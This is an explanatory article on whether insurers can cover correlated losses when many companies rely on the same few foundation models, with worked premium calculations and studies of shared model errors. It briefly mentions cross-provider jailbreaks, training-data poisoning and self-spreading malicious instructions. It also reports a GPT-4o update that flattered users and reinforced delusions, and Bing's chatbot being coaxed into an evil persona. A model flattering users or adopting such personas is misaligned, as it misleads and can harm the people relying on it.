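# Insurability limits for correlated catastrophic losses from shared foundation models

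## What makes a risk insurable

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which many different products and services run. Model providers, the few companies that build the leading models and sell access to them, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Deployers are the far more numerous companies that use a foundation model in their own operations or products, such as an airline whose website answers questions about refunds or a bank whose software reads loan documents. If the model has a flaw, thousands of deployers can lose money in the same week for the same reason.

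Catastrophic losses that hit many customers at once through a shared foundation model are hard to insure. Insurers do best with losses that strike customers one at a time, have a maximum size, and happen often enough to estimate their probability. The study of insurability examines how far a risk can depart from that pattern before insurers stop covering it or cover it only on harsh terms.

### How an insurer pools losses

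An insurance policy swaps an uncertain large loss for a certain small payment, the premium. Suppose a house has a 1% chance each year of a fire that costs $100,000 to repair. Its expected annual loss, the average over many years, is 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. A single owner loses either nothing or $100,000 in any given year, but an insurer with enough such houses pays out close to $1,000 per house.

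Insuring houses against fire works because a fire in one house usually doesn't change the chance of a fire in another. The expected total loss from *n* independent houses grows in proportion to *n*, but the standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total typically strays from the average, grows only with the square root of *n*. As a fraction of the expected loss, the standard deviation is √((1 − p)/(np)), where *p* is the yearly chance of a fire in each house. If *p* is 1%, this is about 100% for 100 houses, where the insurer expects one fire but could easily see none or two. It falls to about 10% for 10,000 houses and about 1% for a million.

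Even a large insurer has bad years, so it holds capital, which is money from investors that covers losses above the expected level. One measure of how much it needs is the 1-in-200-year loss, the yearly loss that the insurer estimates it has a 0.5% chance of exceeding. That loss is about four fires for an insurer of 100 houses, which averages one fire a year, and about 127 fires for an insurer of 10,000 houses, which averages 100. So the small insurer needs about $300,000 of capital to back $100,000 of expected losses, while the large one needs about $2.7 million to back $10 million. Investors want a return on that capital, and customers pay for it through the premium, which has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's running costs and the cost of capital.

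Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, apply this reasoning to AI. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.) If two risks have the same expected loss, the more variable one requires much more capital and therefore costs more to cover. They also describe a point at which pooling stops helping. Once a single event can outweigh everything else in an insurer's portfolio, growth weakens the insurer, because each new policy adds exposure to that event faster than it adds premium to pay for it.

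Insurers have two standard ways to survive a bad year. A policy limit caps what the insurer will pay under one policy, so the insurer knows the most it can lose even if the customer's loss is open-ended. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. The insurer of the 10,000 houses might keep the first $12 million of a year's losses and pay a reinsurer to take the next $20 million. The reinsurer can afford this because it, too, pools independent risks. It holds similar contracts from all over the world, and a bad year for fires in Ohio is rarely a bad year for earthquakes in Japan.

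### Berliner's criteria

Baruch Berliner drew up the standard checklist for insurability in 1982, and scholars have since applied it to terrorism, pandemics, cyberattacks and climate risk. Sources disagree about its length. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list eight criteria. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, list nine. Apart from differences of wording the lists match, except that the shorter one leaves out legal permissibility. The nine are:

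1. Randomness. The loss has to come by chance. Lightning qualifies, and a fire that the owner starts does not.
2. Maximum possible loss. The insurer has to be able to survive the worst case. A warehouse costs a known sum to rebuild; the damage below a burst dam is much harder to cap.
3. Average loss per event. A typical claim should be moderate, like a dented car door. Satellites are harder, because one failed launch can cost hundreds of millions.
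4. Loss frequency, which Leung and colleagues call loss exposure. Car crashes happen every day, so insurers know what they cost. Nobody has a useful claims record for meteorite strikes on shopping centres.
5. Information asymmetry. The buyer should not know too much that the insurer cannot find out. People who already feel ill are keener to buy health cover (adverse selection), and a driver with theft cover may stop locking the car (moral hazard).
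6. Adequate premium. The price has to pay the insurer and still suit the buyer. For a house that floods every second year, a fair premium is half the flood damage, every year.
7. Acceptable cover limits. A policy that pays at most $5,000 on a $300,000 house is hardly worth having.
8. Consistency with public policy. A policy that paid drunk drivers' fines would defeat the purpose of the fines.
9. Legal permissibility. In many countries the law forbids a person to buy life insurance on a stranger.

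Independence has no line of its own here, which is surprising given how much of the arithmetic hangs on it. Jia and colleagues bring it in under loss frequency, where they ask for a large pool of similar risks. Leung and colleagues promote it to a separate criterion. Their working version has six:

1. the loss is random;
2. insurers can assess its probability and severity;
3. losses are independent of one another;
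4. the maximum loss has a bound;
5. some premium is acceptable to both buyer and insurer;
6. the policyholder neither causes the loss on purpose nor grows careless because of the cover.

The shorter list covers average loss and loss frequency under assessability, cover limits under the bound on maximum loss, and public policy mostly under the last criterion. It is easier to use and emphasizes the right criteria for AI, but it has no clear place for adverse selection.

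### Why insurers still cover hurricanes

Few risks pass all these tests, and failing one seldom rules out cover. Hurricane losses, for example, are far from independent. If a single storm with a 1% yearly chance wrecked all 10,000 houses in the earlier example, the expected loss would still be $10 million a year, but a year with the storm would cost $1 billion. Insurers still sell windstorm cover, but they charge for the extra capital they need, limit payouts and have homeowners pay the first part of any loss. They also pass much of the remaining risk to reinsurers, who pool it with the risk of unrelated disasters elsewhere.

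Leung and colleagues explain why this is possible. The trigger of a hurricane loss comes from outside the insured group, and the damage scales with wind speed, which can be measured. Given the wind speed and a map of insured houses, a modeller can estimate the losses, and can repeat the exercise for thousands of simulated storms. A foundation model failure, by contrast, starts inside a product that all the policyholders use, and there is no accepted scale for its severity.

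That explanation is incomplete because the size of a loss matters as well as its measurability. Leung and colleagues put pandemics in the same reinsurable group as hurricanes, but Trout and colleagues use COVID-19 as an example of a catastrophe too big for private markets. A pandemic has an external trigger and plenty of measurements, but these did not help much when COVID-19 caused losses nearly everywhere at once. For AI, Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none for larger ones. For comparison, they put US losses from the September 11 attacks at roughly $150 billion and from COVID-19 at $20 trillion, both in 2026 dollars.

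So a risk can be insurable up to one sum and uninsurable above it, or insurable at a premium that few customers will pay.

### Shared models and accumulation risk

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces claims on many of an insurer's policies at once. Property insurers manage it with maps. A map can show that two warehouses with different owners and trades stand on the same riverbank, where one flood could damage both. The insurer can then stop adding policies in that flood plain or buy more reinsurance for it.

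For AI, the equivalent map would show which model each policyholder depends on. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues repeated another firm's 2025 figure that three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments. If that is roughly right, an insurer could cover hospitals, retailers and law firms in twenty countries and still have most of its AI exposure tied to three companies.

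The 80% figure should be treated with caution. Trout and colleagues credit it to a 2025 report on AI in large companies by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, one of the three providers. They cite the same report for the growth in companies' spending on AI, and they describe the 80% in one place as a share of deployments and in another as a share of the market, which can differ. A few heavy users can account for most spending while many small deployers use other models, and an insurer with thousands of small policies cares more about the number of deployers. Trout and colleagues also note that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents (AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight) rely on the same three providers. It is safe to say that the market is highly concentrated, but not exactly how concentrated.

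Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run, according to Trout and colleagues, so deployers that use different models may still share a data centre.

Trout and colleagues distinguish three ways for losses to share a cause, and having the same provider is only one of them. An insurer would need to watch for each differently.

A single point of failure is one component that many companies depend on. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, found that the result flattered users and reinforced delusions, and reversed the update about a week later. Every product that used the updated model got the change at the same time. Withdrawing an old model can have a similar effect, since all its users have to move to something less familiar. An insurer can at least count this kind of exposure by asking each policyholder which model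 it uses and adding up the policy limits.

Providers run several families of models, which do not all fail in the same way, and most application developers keep a rival provider's model ready as a backup. Both reduce the risk of correlated losses. The backup helps more with outages than with wrong answers, because software switches over when the first model stops responding but may never do so if that model keeps giving fluent, wrong answers.

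A shared weakness is a flaw that separate systems have in common although no single component connects them. Researchers have demonstrated jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) that work across models from different providers, and ways to poison the public data that all providers train on. The weakness can also be legal. A single appeal court ruling that widened deployers' liability would immediately raise expected claims for all of them, whichever model they use. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system, similarly treats dependence on a few providers and similarity among models as separate sources of danger. Similar models can push many firms into the same positions. An insurer that spread its policies across providers would therefore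 be less protected against shared weaknesses than it thought. So far, the technical attacks that Trout and colleagues cite as examples of shared weaknesses are demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

The remaining form is a failure that spreads through interaction. Each system may work tolerably on its own, but their effects on one another cause damage, as in a bank run or a stock market crash fed by trading programs. In an early, harmless example from 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, and the character became easier to bring out. This exposure depends on who exchanges messages with whom, and some of those parties will be uninsured or insured elsewhere, so an insurer cannot find it by counting policies per provider.

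These forms overlap somewhat. Trout and colleagues classify self-copying malicious instructions, which pass from one agent to the next, under shared weaknesses, although they also spread through interaction. A real event could well begin as one form and turn into another.

### How AI scores against the criteria

Jia and colleagues rated generative AI on all nine of Berliner's criteria, using green for minimal problems, yellow for some and red for a violation of insurability under traditional models. All the red ratings were among the five actuarial criteria, which come first in the list above. The maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry stood out as problems.

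Jia and colleagues argue that faulty or malicious code from a model could disrupt services on a large scale, and that errors in healthcare or finance could run for a long time before anyone noticed. Regulatory fines and damaged reputations push up the average claim. Insurers struggle to check how a customer manages its AI, particularly since the customer may modify the system after buying the policy. Jia and colleagues are more hopeful about loss frequency. Data are scarce now, but they expect enough losses in the medium term to learn from. They call their assessment subjective, and it is best taken as informed opinion. It also rates generative AI as a single risk, so an invented refund policy and an industry-wide breakdown receive the same ratings.

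The same report includes a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers may overstate demand, because all respondents already used the technology and none had to commit to buying cover. Interest was strongest among heavy users and companies that had already suffered severe failures, which is consistent with adverse selection.

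Leung and colleagues score each peril separately. The two most relevant here are hallucination, where a model confidently states something false, and foundation model concentration, where one provider's failure affects many policyholders.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Foundation model concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Met | Met |
| Assessable probability and severity | Met | Partly met |
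| Independence | Met | Violated |
| Bounded maximum loss | Met | Violated |
| Acceptable premium | Met | Violated |
| No intent or moral hazard | Met | Met |

On this scoring, the ordinary error is a normal insurance risk and the shared failure is close to uninsurable. Some of the scores are debatable. Leung and colleagues call the maximum loss from concentration unbounded because the number of users keeps growing. That may be true of the economy's loss, but an insurer that writes limits into its policies can never owe more than the sum of those limits, though that sum could still be painfully large. They also say that a premium covering the worst correlated loss would exceed anything customers would plausibly pay. This may well be right, but they offer no calculation to support it.

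The bigger difficulty is that the two rows overlap. One of Leung and colleagues' examples of a concentrated failure is a model update that introduces hallucinations on a certain class of prompts. Hallucination is the peril with six ticks, but here it affects every deployer at once. Its tick for independence is correct only if the errors at different companies have different causes.

Air Canada's chatbot invented a rule about refunds for bereaved travellers, and a tribunal made the airline honour it. Selby (2024), in *Un-Insurable Generative AI Harms*, places errors of this type at the lowest of four levels, where one user gets a single wrong answer. At the second level, one company's system gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a popular question. At the third, a hacker alters one company's model. At the fourth, an attacker alters the model at the provider, or switches off its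 safeguards, for every deployer at once. Selby thought insurers would very probably cover the first two levels, that cover for the hacked deployer might be less affordable, and that the attack on the provider might fail Berliner's criteria. This ranking is a judgement from early 2024 with no claims data behind it, but it shows that a customer could suffer the same loss as the Air Canada passenger in an attack that harms many others at the same time.

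Trout and colleagues think that insurers can separate ordinary errors from the tail, the rare and very large losses. They argue that deployers are numerous enough for pooling to work, provided that insurers use exclusions (wording that removes a cause of loss from cover) and lower limits to contain accumulated losses. In effect, insurers would cover the ordinary errors and leave the tail to someone else. It is unclear whether private insurers can do that when the small claim and the catastrophe may begin with the same flaw in the same model.

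## A worked example: one thousand companies using one model

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers that all use the same foundation model. Each deployer has a 2% chance a year of an AI error that costs it $5 million, and each policy pays that loss in full, up to a limit of $5 million a year. The insurer should expect 20 claims a year, or $100 million. All numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named. Nobody yet has the claims records to replace them with real ones, but the arithmetic still shows which numbers matter and by how much.

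Laszka and Grossklags (2015), in *Should Cyber-Insurance Providers Invest in Software Security?*, built a similar model for ordinary software. In it, a company can suffer an incident through a fault of its own, such as a weak password, or through a flaw in a program that many other companies also run. An insurer can pool the risk from weak passwords, but a flaw in a shared program hits all its users together. The insurer can't tell from each company's overall risk how much of it is shared. For example, if two companies each have a 50% chance of an incident, the chance that both have one is 25% if they share no software and 50% if they run exactly the same programs and have no other faults.

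### If the errors are unrelated

If the 1,000 deployers' errors are independent, the number of claims follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4 claims ($22 million). The chance of more than 32 claims in a year is just under 0.5%, so the 1-in-200-year loss is 32 × $5 million, or $160 million.

The insurer needs $60 million of capital above its expected claims. If investors want 10% a year on that money, the charge is $6 million, and total premiums are $106 million, or $106,000 for each of the 1,000 policies. This leaves out running costs and investment income. Laszka and Grossklags use the same rule. Their insurer holds just enough capital to keep its chance of ruin below a chosen level, and the cost of that capital is one of its expenses.

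### Adding a common shock

A common shock is a single event, such as a faulty update to the model, that raises the chance of loss for many policyholders at once. We assume that a shock has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that each deployer has a 50% chance of a claim when it does. A shock year then produces about 500 claims, totaling $2.5 billion.

For a fair comparison, the average has to stay where it was, so the chance of a claim in a normal year must come down a little. If that chance is *q*, then

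0.99*q* + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.02,

which makes *q* about 1.5%. In a normal year the insurer now expects 15 claims, or $76 million. Each deployer still has a 2% chance of a loss, and the insurer's expected claims are still $100 million.

The 1-in-200-year loss is $2.5 billion, nearly 16 times the earlier figure. Shock years make up the worst 1% of all years, so the worst 0.5% is the worse half of the shock years. That half begins at 500 claims, the median for a shock year.

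### Why a correlation of 0.12 is large

The correlation between any two deployers' losses is only about 0.12, which sounds mild. It comes from the shock alone. Once we know whether the shock has happened, two deployers' errors are independent, so their covariance equals the variance of the claim probability they share:

0.01 × 0.99 × (0.5 − 0.015)² ≈ 0.0023.

Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single deployer's outcome, 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, gives a correlation of 0.12. If one deployer has a claim this year, the chance that another given deployer also has one rises from 2% to about 14%.

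For *n* policies with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of the total is

*n*σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With independent losses, the bracket equals 1. With 1,000 policies and a correlation of 0.12, it is about 120, because each policy is correlated with 999 others. The standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of that, rising from $22 million to about $242 million. As *n* grows, the relative spread of the total levels off at that of a pool of 1/ρ independent policies, which here is about eight. The spread is already close to that level with a thousand deployers on one model, so expanding to a million would hardly reduce it.

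The correlation still doesn't determine the tail. Suppose that instead of a rare disaster, there is a moderately bad year one year in seven, when 14% of deployers claim, and almost no claims in other years. The average and correlation are the same, but the 1-in-200-year loss is only about $0.8 billion. An insurer that put the right average and correlation into a normal curve would get about $0.7 billion, less than a third of the true 1-in-200-year loss in the rare-disaster case. In *Cyber-Insurance Revisited*, a conference talk on insuring companies that run the same software, Böhme (2005) listed the use of correlation as one of his own model's unrealistic features.

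### What the capital costs the customer

The insurer now needs $2.4 billion above its expected claims. Holding that money costs $240 million a year at 10%, which raises the premium to $340,000 per policy. On average, customers get back only $100,000 of that in claims.

The 10% charge is a guess and may be low. *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026), by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, put reinsurers' return on equity at 19.9% for the first half of 2026 and forecast 16.5% to 17.5% for the full year. It also said such returns are well above what investors require, so they are probably an upper bound for the charge. At 17%, the premium would be $508,000.

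Laszka and Grossklags's model can be used to test Leung and colleagues' claim that customers would refuse such a premium. In the model, a company values its wealth on a logarithmic scale, so losing half of it is equally bad for a large company and a small one. A company with wealth *W* that faces a loss *L* with probability *R* will then pay at most *W*[1 − (1 − *L*/*W*)^*R*]. With the numbers used here, a company worth $10 million would pay up to about $138,000, so it would buy the policy at $106,000 but not at $340,000. At the higher price, only companies worth barely more than $5 million would buy, because the loss would nearly ruin them. Real companies also buy cover because a client or lender requires it, which the formula does not take into account.

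Böhme got a similar result from a model with one shared risk factor. For customers with moderate risk aversion and a 1% yearly chance of loss, he calculated the highest correlation at which they would still buy cover. It was 0.11 for a customer whose remaining wealth after a loss would be a fifth of the loss, and 0.01 for one whose remaining wealth would be five times the loss. The limit was far higher when losses were more likely or customers were more risk-averse. Small policies against unlikely losses disappear first, and Böhme thought these were the policies a mass market needed.

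If the insurer excludes failures of the shared model, it can charge about $80,000. Covering them adds about $260,000 to each premium, though the shock's average cost is $25,000 per policy. Exclusions are therefore tempting even to an insurer that believes the shock is very unlikely.

### Three providers instead of one

If the deployers are instead divided equally among three providers, each has its own independent 1% chance of a shock that makes half of its customers claim. At least one provider has a shock in about 3% of years, so bad years are three times as common. But a single shock now produces about 167 claims, plus about ten unrelated claims from the other providers' customers. The 1-in-200-year loss falls to about $0.9 billion and the premium to about $180,000. Two providers have shocks in the same year only about once in 3,400 years.

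Spreading customers across platforms can help even when the alternatives are small. Böhme compared an unlimited pool of customers on a dominant platform, whose losses were correlated, with a limited pool on a rival platform, whose losses he assumed were independent. With a 10% yearly chance of loss and a correlation of 0.1 on the dominant platform, the rival's customers got the lower premium once the rival had 80 customers. At a correlation of 0.01, the rival needed 5,000 customers.

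All this depends on the providers' models failing independently, which experiments can partly test. If a weakness common to all three models accounted for more than half of each provider's 1%, the insurer's 1-in-200-year loss would go back to nearly $2.5 billion. Different suppliers may also be less separate than they look. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns insurers that buying their own risk models from several vendors does nothing to diversify errors in a foundation model underneath them all.

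### A shock too rare to count

If the companies again share one provider, but the shock's probability is 0.4% (once in 250 years) instead of 1%, the chance of a claim in a normal year has to be about 1.8% to keep the average at 2%. The shock would still cost $2.5 billion.

The 1-in-200-year loss falls to $160 million, the same as with no shock. Shock years now make up only the worst 0.4% of years, so the 0.5% boundary is among normal years with bad luck. An insurer that sets its capital by this measure again holds $60 million and charges $106,000. If the shock comes, it has $166 million of premiums and capital to pay $2.5 billion in claims, so customers get less than seven cents on the dollar.

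EU law uses this measure. It requires insurers to hold at least enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes over one year, as set out in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page of the EU insurance supervisor's rulebook. The requirement applies to the whole company and covers "all quantifiable risks", so an AI portfolio would be one part of the calculation.

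Competition discourages an insurer from holding the full $2.4 billion, because it would have to charge about $340,000 for a policy that its rivals sell for $106,000. In most years the two policies would perform identically, and a customer would have trouble telling which insurer could pay after a shock. As a result, insurers may leave the tail risk out of their prices even if they all know it exists.

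An insurer that knows about the shock at least charges for its average cost, which is 0.4% of $2.5 billion, or $10 million. That comes to $10,000 per policy. An insurer that sets prices from past claims may not include this cost. There is a 96% chance that ten years of records would contain no shock, in which case the insurer would estimate expected claims at about $90 million. Its premiums would then be too low to cover average claims, and would also leave out the cost of capital.

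Switzerland's solvency test uses a better measure, the 99% shortfall, which Swiss Re's *Methodology and valuation* defines as the average unexpected loss in the worst 1% of years. This average includes the 0.4% of years with a shock, in proportion to their probability and size. The table compares the two measures in the invented portfolio, with expected claims held at $100 million and the capital charge at 10%.

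| Yearly chance of the shock | 1-in-200-year loss | Premium based on it | Average loss in the worst 1% of years | Premium based on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $160 million | $106,000 | $0.4 billion | $130,000 |
| 0.4% | $160 million | $106,000 | $1.1 billion | $199,000 |
| 0.6% | $2.4 billion | $333,000 | $1.6 billion | $246,000 |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $340,000 | $2.5 billion | $340,000 |
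| 2% | $2.6 billion | $346,000 | $2.6 billion | $346,000 |

The shortfall measure rises steadily, while the 1-in-200 measure jumps at 0.5% and is nearly flat on either side. Changing the threshold would only move the jump. Trout and colleagues want modellers to estimate 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year losses for AI catastrophes, but even a 1-in-250-year estimate would miss a shock with a 0.3% chance. Under the shortfall measure, a premium of $199,000 pays for about $1 billion of capital, so the insurer would still fail in a $2.5 billion year, although it would leave less unpaid and would have charged something for the risk.

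### The price of not knowing the probability

An insurer using the 1-in-200 measure has to know whether the shock's annual probability is 0.4% or 0.6%, because the premium triples between those two values. No realistic amount of experience can settle that. If the true annual chance is 1%, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a shock. Ruling out a 1% annual chance with 95% confidence would take about 300 shock-free years, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

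Leung and colleagues consider the probability partly assessable because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish status pages and incident reports, but they add that the record is sparse. Such records are most useful for assessing frequent, short failures, and they probably contain no event like the shock in this example.

Uncertainty about the shock's probability also raises the premium. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 75% chance that the probability is 0.2% and a 25% chance that it is 2%. Its overall estimate is the weighted average, 0.65%. This is above the threshold, so the 1-in-200-year loss is about $2.4 billion and each customer's premium is about $334,000. If the insurer learned that the lower figure was right, the premium would fall by $228,000 to $106,000.

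A less careful insurer could use its most likely estimate, 0.2%, and charge $106,000. Customers would prefer that insurer, and its price would probably look right for many years.

Laszka and Grossklags suggest that insurers should pay to make widely used software safer, since this lowers the shared risk that forces them to hold so much capital. Cutting the shock's probability from 1% to 0.4% in the example would save the insurer $234 million a year in capital charges. However, under the 1-in-200 measure, almost the whole saving comes from crossing the 0.5% line. Cutting the probability further, from 0.4% to 0.1%, would save no capital, even though it would remove three quarters of the remaining danger. The insurer might also have few ways to spend money on making the model safer, because although it can pay outsiders to fix open-source software, it can't repair a model that belongs to somebody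 else.

### Is the maximum loss really unbounded?

The insurer in the example can pay out at most $5 billion, the sum of its 1,000 policy limits, so Leung and colleagues' claim that the maximum loss has no bound is wrong in this case. The maximum rises with each policy, but the insurer decides how many to sell. However, it may not be able to hold enough capital to cover the maximum. Doing so would take $4.9 billion and raise the premium to $590,000.

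The policy wording has to support this. If the limit applied to each claim, with no annual total, one company could make several claims, each up to the limit. Some liability policies also pay legal defence costs on top of the limit. The same failure could lead to claims under other policies the insurer has sold to the same companies, such as cyber or professional liability cover, and those would need counting too.

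Lower limits reduce the sums involved but not the price per dollar of cover. If the limit were $1 million, every dollar figure in the example would fall to a fifth, and the customer would pay $68,000 for a fifth of the protection. Insurers now control AI accumulation risk mainly with exclusions and with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call these tools blunt but effective, and doubt that they will be enough for a mature market.

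For society, the claim by Leung and colleagues is much closer to the truth. If the shock cost each of the 500 affected deployers $40 million, the total would be $20 billion, of which the insurer would pay $2.5 billion. The other $17.5 billion would fall on the deployers, their customers and anyone else the error had harmed. Losses at uninsured companies would add to that total.

### When sharing the loss fails

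The $340,000 premium assumes that the insurer sets aside $2.4 billion for this portfolio alone, which is too pessimistic. Reinsurers use the same capital to back several unrelated catastrophes. Suppose a reinsurer takes on ten portfolios with this size and loss distribution, one exposed to the AI model, one to Florida hurricanes, one to earthquakes in Japan and so on. The chance of two or more catastrophes in one year is about 0.43%, so the 1-in-200 year contains just one, plus ordinary claims from the other portfolios. The reinsurer therefore needs about $2.4 billion of capital for all ten portfolios, roughly the same as for one alone, and the premium falls to about $124,000.

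That figure is somewhat too low, because 0.43% falls just within the range the measure ignores. But using the 99% shortfall instead gives a premium of only about $133,000, and the company worth $10 million would buy the policy at either price. The premium is therefore unaffordable only if the capital behind it backs no other risks, and Leung and colleagues' argument is too strong for a single AI portfolio of this size.

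Pooling ten AI portfolios that all depend on the same model would leave the premium at $340,000, because one shock would hit all ten and cost $25 billion.

Sharing can also fail when the risks are separate. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models a market with enough capacity (the total loss that insurers and reinsurers are willing and able to cover) to share its catastrophe risks fully. In the model, insurers may still refuse to sell catastrophe cover or take part in reinsurance. Such a trap can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, meaning that their owners can't lose more than they have invested.

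In a simplified case, seven insurers each cover the users of a different model. Each model has an independent 1% chance each year of causing a $2.5 billion shock, and an insurer fails if it has to pay more than $400 million. An insurer on its own therefore fails in 1% of years. If two insurers share their losses equally, either shock costs each of them $1.25 billion, so both fail in about 2% of years. With six, each share is $417 million, which is still slightly too much, and the chance of failure rises to nearly 6%. With all seven, each share falls to $357 million, so they all survive a single shock and fail only if two or more occur in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.2%.

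All seven insurers would be safer in the full pool, but every smaller pool is more dangerous than staying out, so no insurer wants to join first. Because of limited liability, the owners lose the same $400 million whether their company owes $1.25 billion or $2.5 billion, so halving the debt does not help them. It would still matter to their customers, because after a shock an insurer on its own could pay only $400 million of the $2.5 billion, while six together could pay $2.4 billion.

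Heavy tails extend the problem to losses of any size. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α) when *x* is large, so that a smaller α means a heavier tail. If an insurer swaps one whole risk for half of each of two, a loss must be twice as large to hurt it equally. A loss that large is 2^(−α) times as likely from each risk, but there are now two risks, so the insurer's chance of being hurt that badly changes by a factor of about 2^(1−α), or *n*^(1−α) with *n* risks. If α is 2, sharing between two insurers halves that chance. If α is ½, sharing raises a 5% chance to about 7%, and adding more partners raises it further.

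A tail with α below 1 is extreme because its average loss is infinite. Policy limits cap insured losses, so their average is finite and a large enough pool reduces the danger again. Sharing can still hurt across a wide range of smaller pool sizes. Nobody has the data to estimate α for AI losses.

A trap also requires that the market could carry the risks if every insurer joined the pool. The seven insurers in the example could, because their customers' models fail separately. If all seven covered users of the same model, the shock would cost them $17.5 billion in total, and they can afford to lose only $2.8 billion. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could help insurers escape a trap by coordinating them. Coordination would bring insurers whose customers use separate models into a working pool, but with a shared model each insurer would still owe $2.5 billion.

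## Experiments on whether AI models make the same mistakes

Dividing the deployers among three providers nearly halved the premium in the worked example, but that result assumes the providers' models fail independently. Researchers have tested part of that assumption by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Models from different companies share far more errors than random guessing would produce. Whether the models' users would also suffer insured losses together depends on many factors that these tests don't measure.

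### Shared wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models, the foundation models that work with text. They took most of their data from two public leaderboards, each of which records models' answers to a shared set of multiple-choice exam questions. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

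The experiment measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Questions on Helm have three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to about 13%, but the average pair still matched 42% of the time.

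Sharing a developer was associated with surprisingly little extra agreement, about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed about 60% of the time, and Kim and colleagues' regression gives about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Deployers presumably prefer accurate models, so the models that matter most to an insurer are likely to make the most similar errors.

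In one unusual case, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An insurer relying on names alone would have counted them as separate risks.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. These rejections are closer to an insured event than exam errors are, because rejected applicants can sue for discrimination, and an applicant rejected by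 all 20 employers could sue each of them. But all the employers had the same vacancy, and some applicants were probably a poor fit for it, so part of the agreement between models may have been justified.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

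CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, but the measure also works with the chosen answers alone.

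Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 900 right. The table compares the result expected if their errors were independent with an invented result in which they share more errors.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 840 |
| Only one right | 180 | 120 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 24 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 16 |

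The models with shared errors agree on 864 of 1,000 questions, but independent models would have agreed on about 813, so CAPA is (0.864 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.27.

Kim and colleagues' measure for the same pair is 24 out of 40, or 60%, which is also the Helm average. It would still be 60% if both models had been wrong on only ten questions and had given the same wrong answer on six of them. The measure gives the share of joint errors that match, but not the number of joint errors. An insurer would usually care more about that number, since two deployers can both lose money on the same question even if their models give different wrong answers. CAPA combines both quantities in one score, so it can't separate them either.

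Goel and colleagues found that by this measure, models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so the trend is not simply the result of capable models agreeing on correct answers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with their cruder measure. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, including Meta's Llama 3 series. If the trend has continued, the mistakes of today's models are even more similar.

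### Similar models or hard questions?

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, disputes what such numbers mean. On 27,842 questions, the median CAPA score between models was high, at 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018, which is close to zero. The two figures come from different measures, so they are not fully comparable. On this reading, models mostly fail together because some questions are hard for all of them.

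Suppose 160 of the 1,000 questions above are hard, and each model gets half of those wrong but only 20 of the other 840. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent within each group. Both models will still be wrong on about 40 questions, four times as many as the ten expected from their overall accuracy, even though the models are unrelated.

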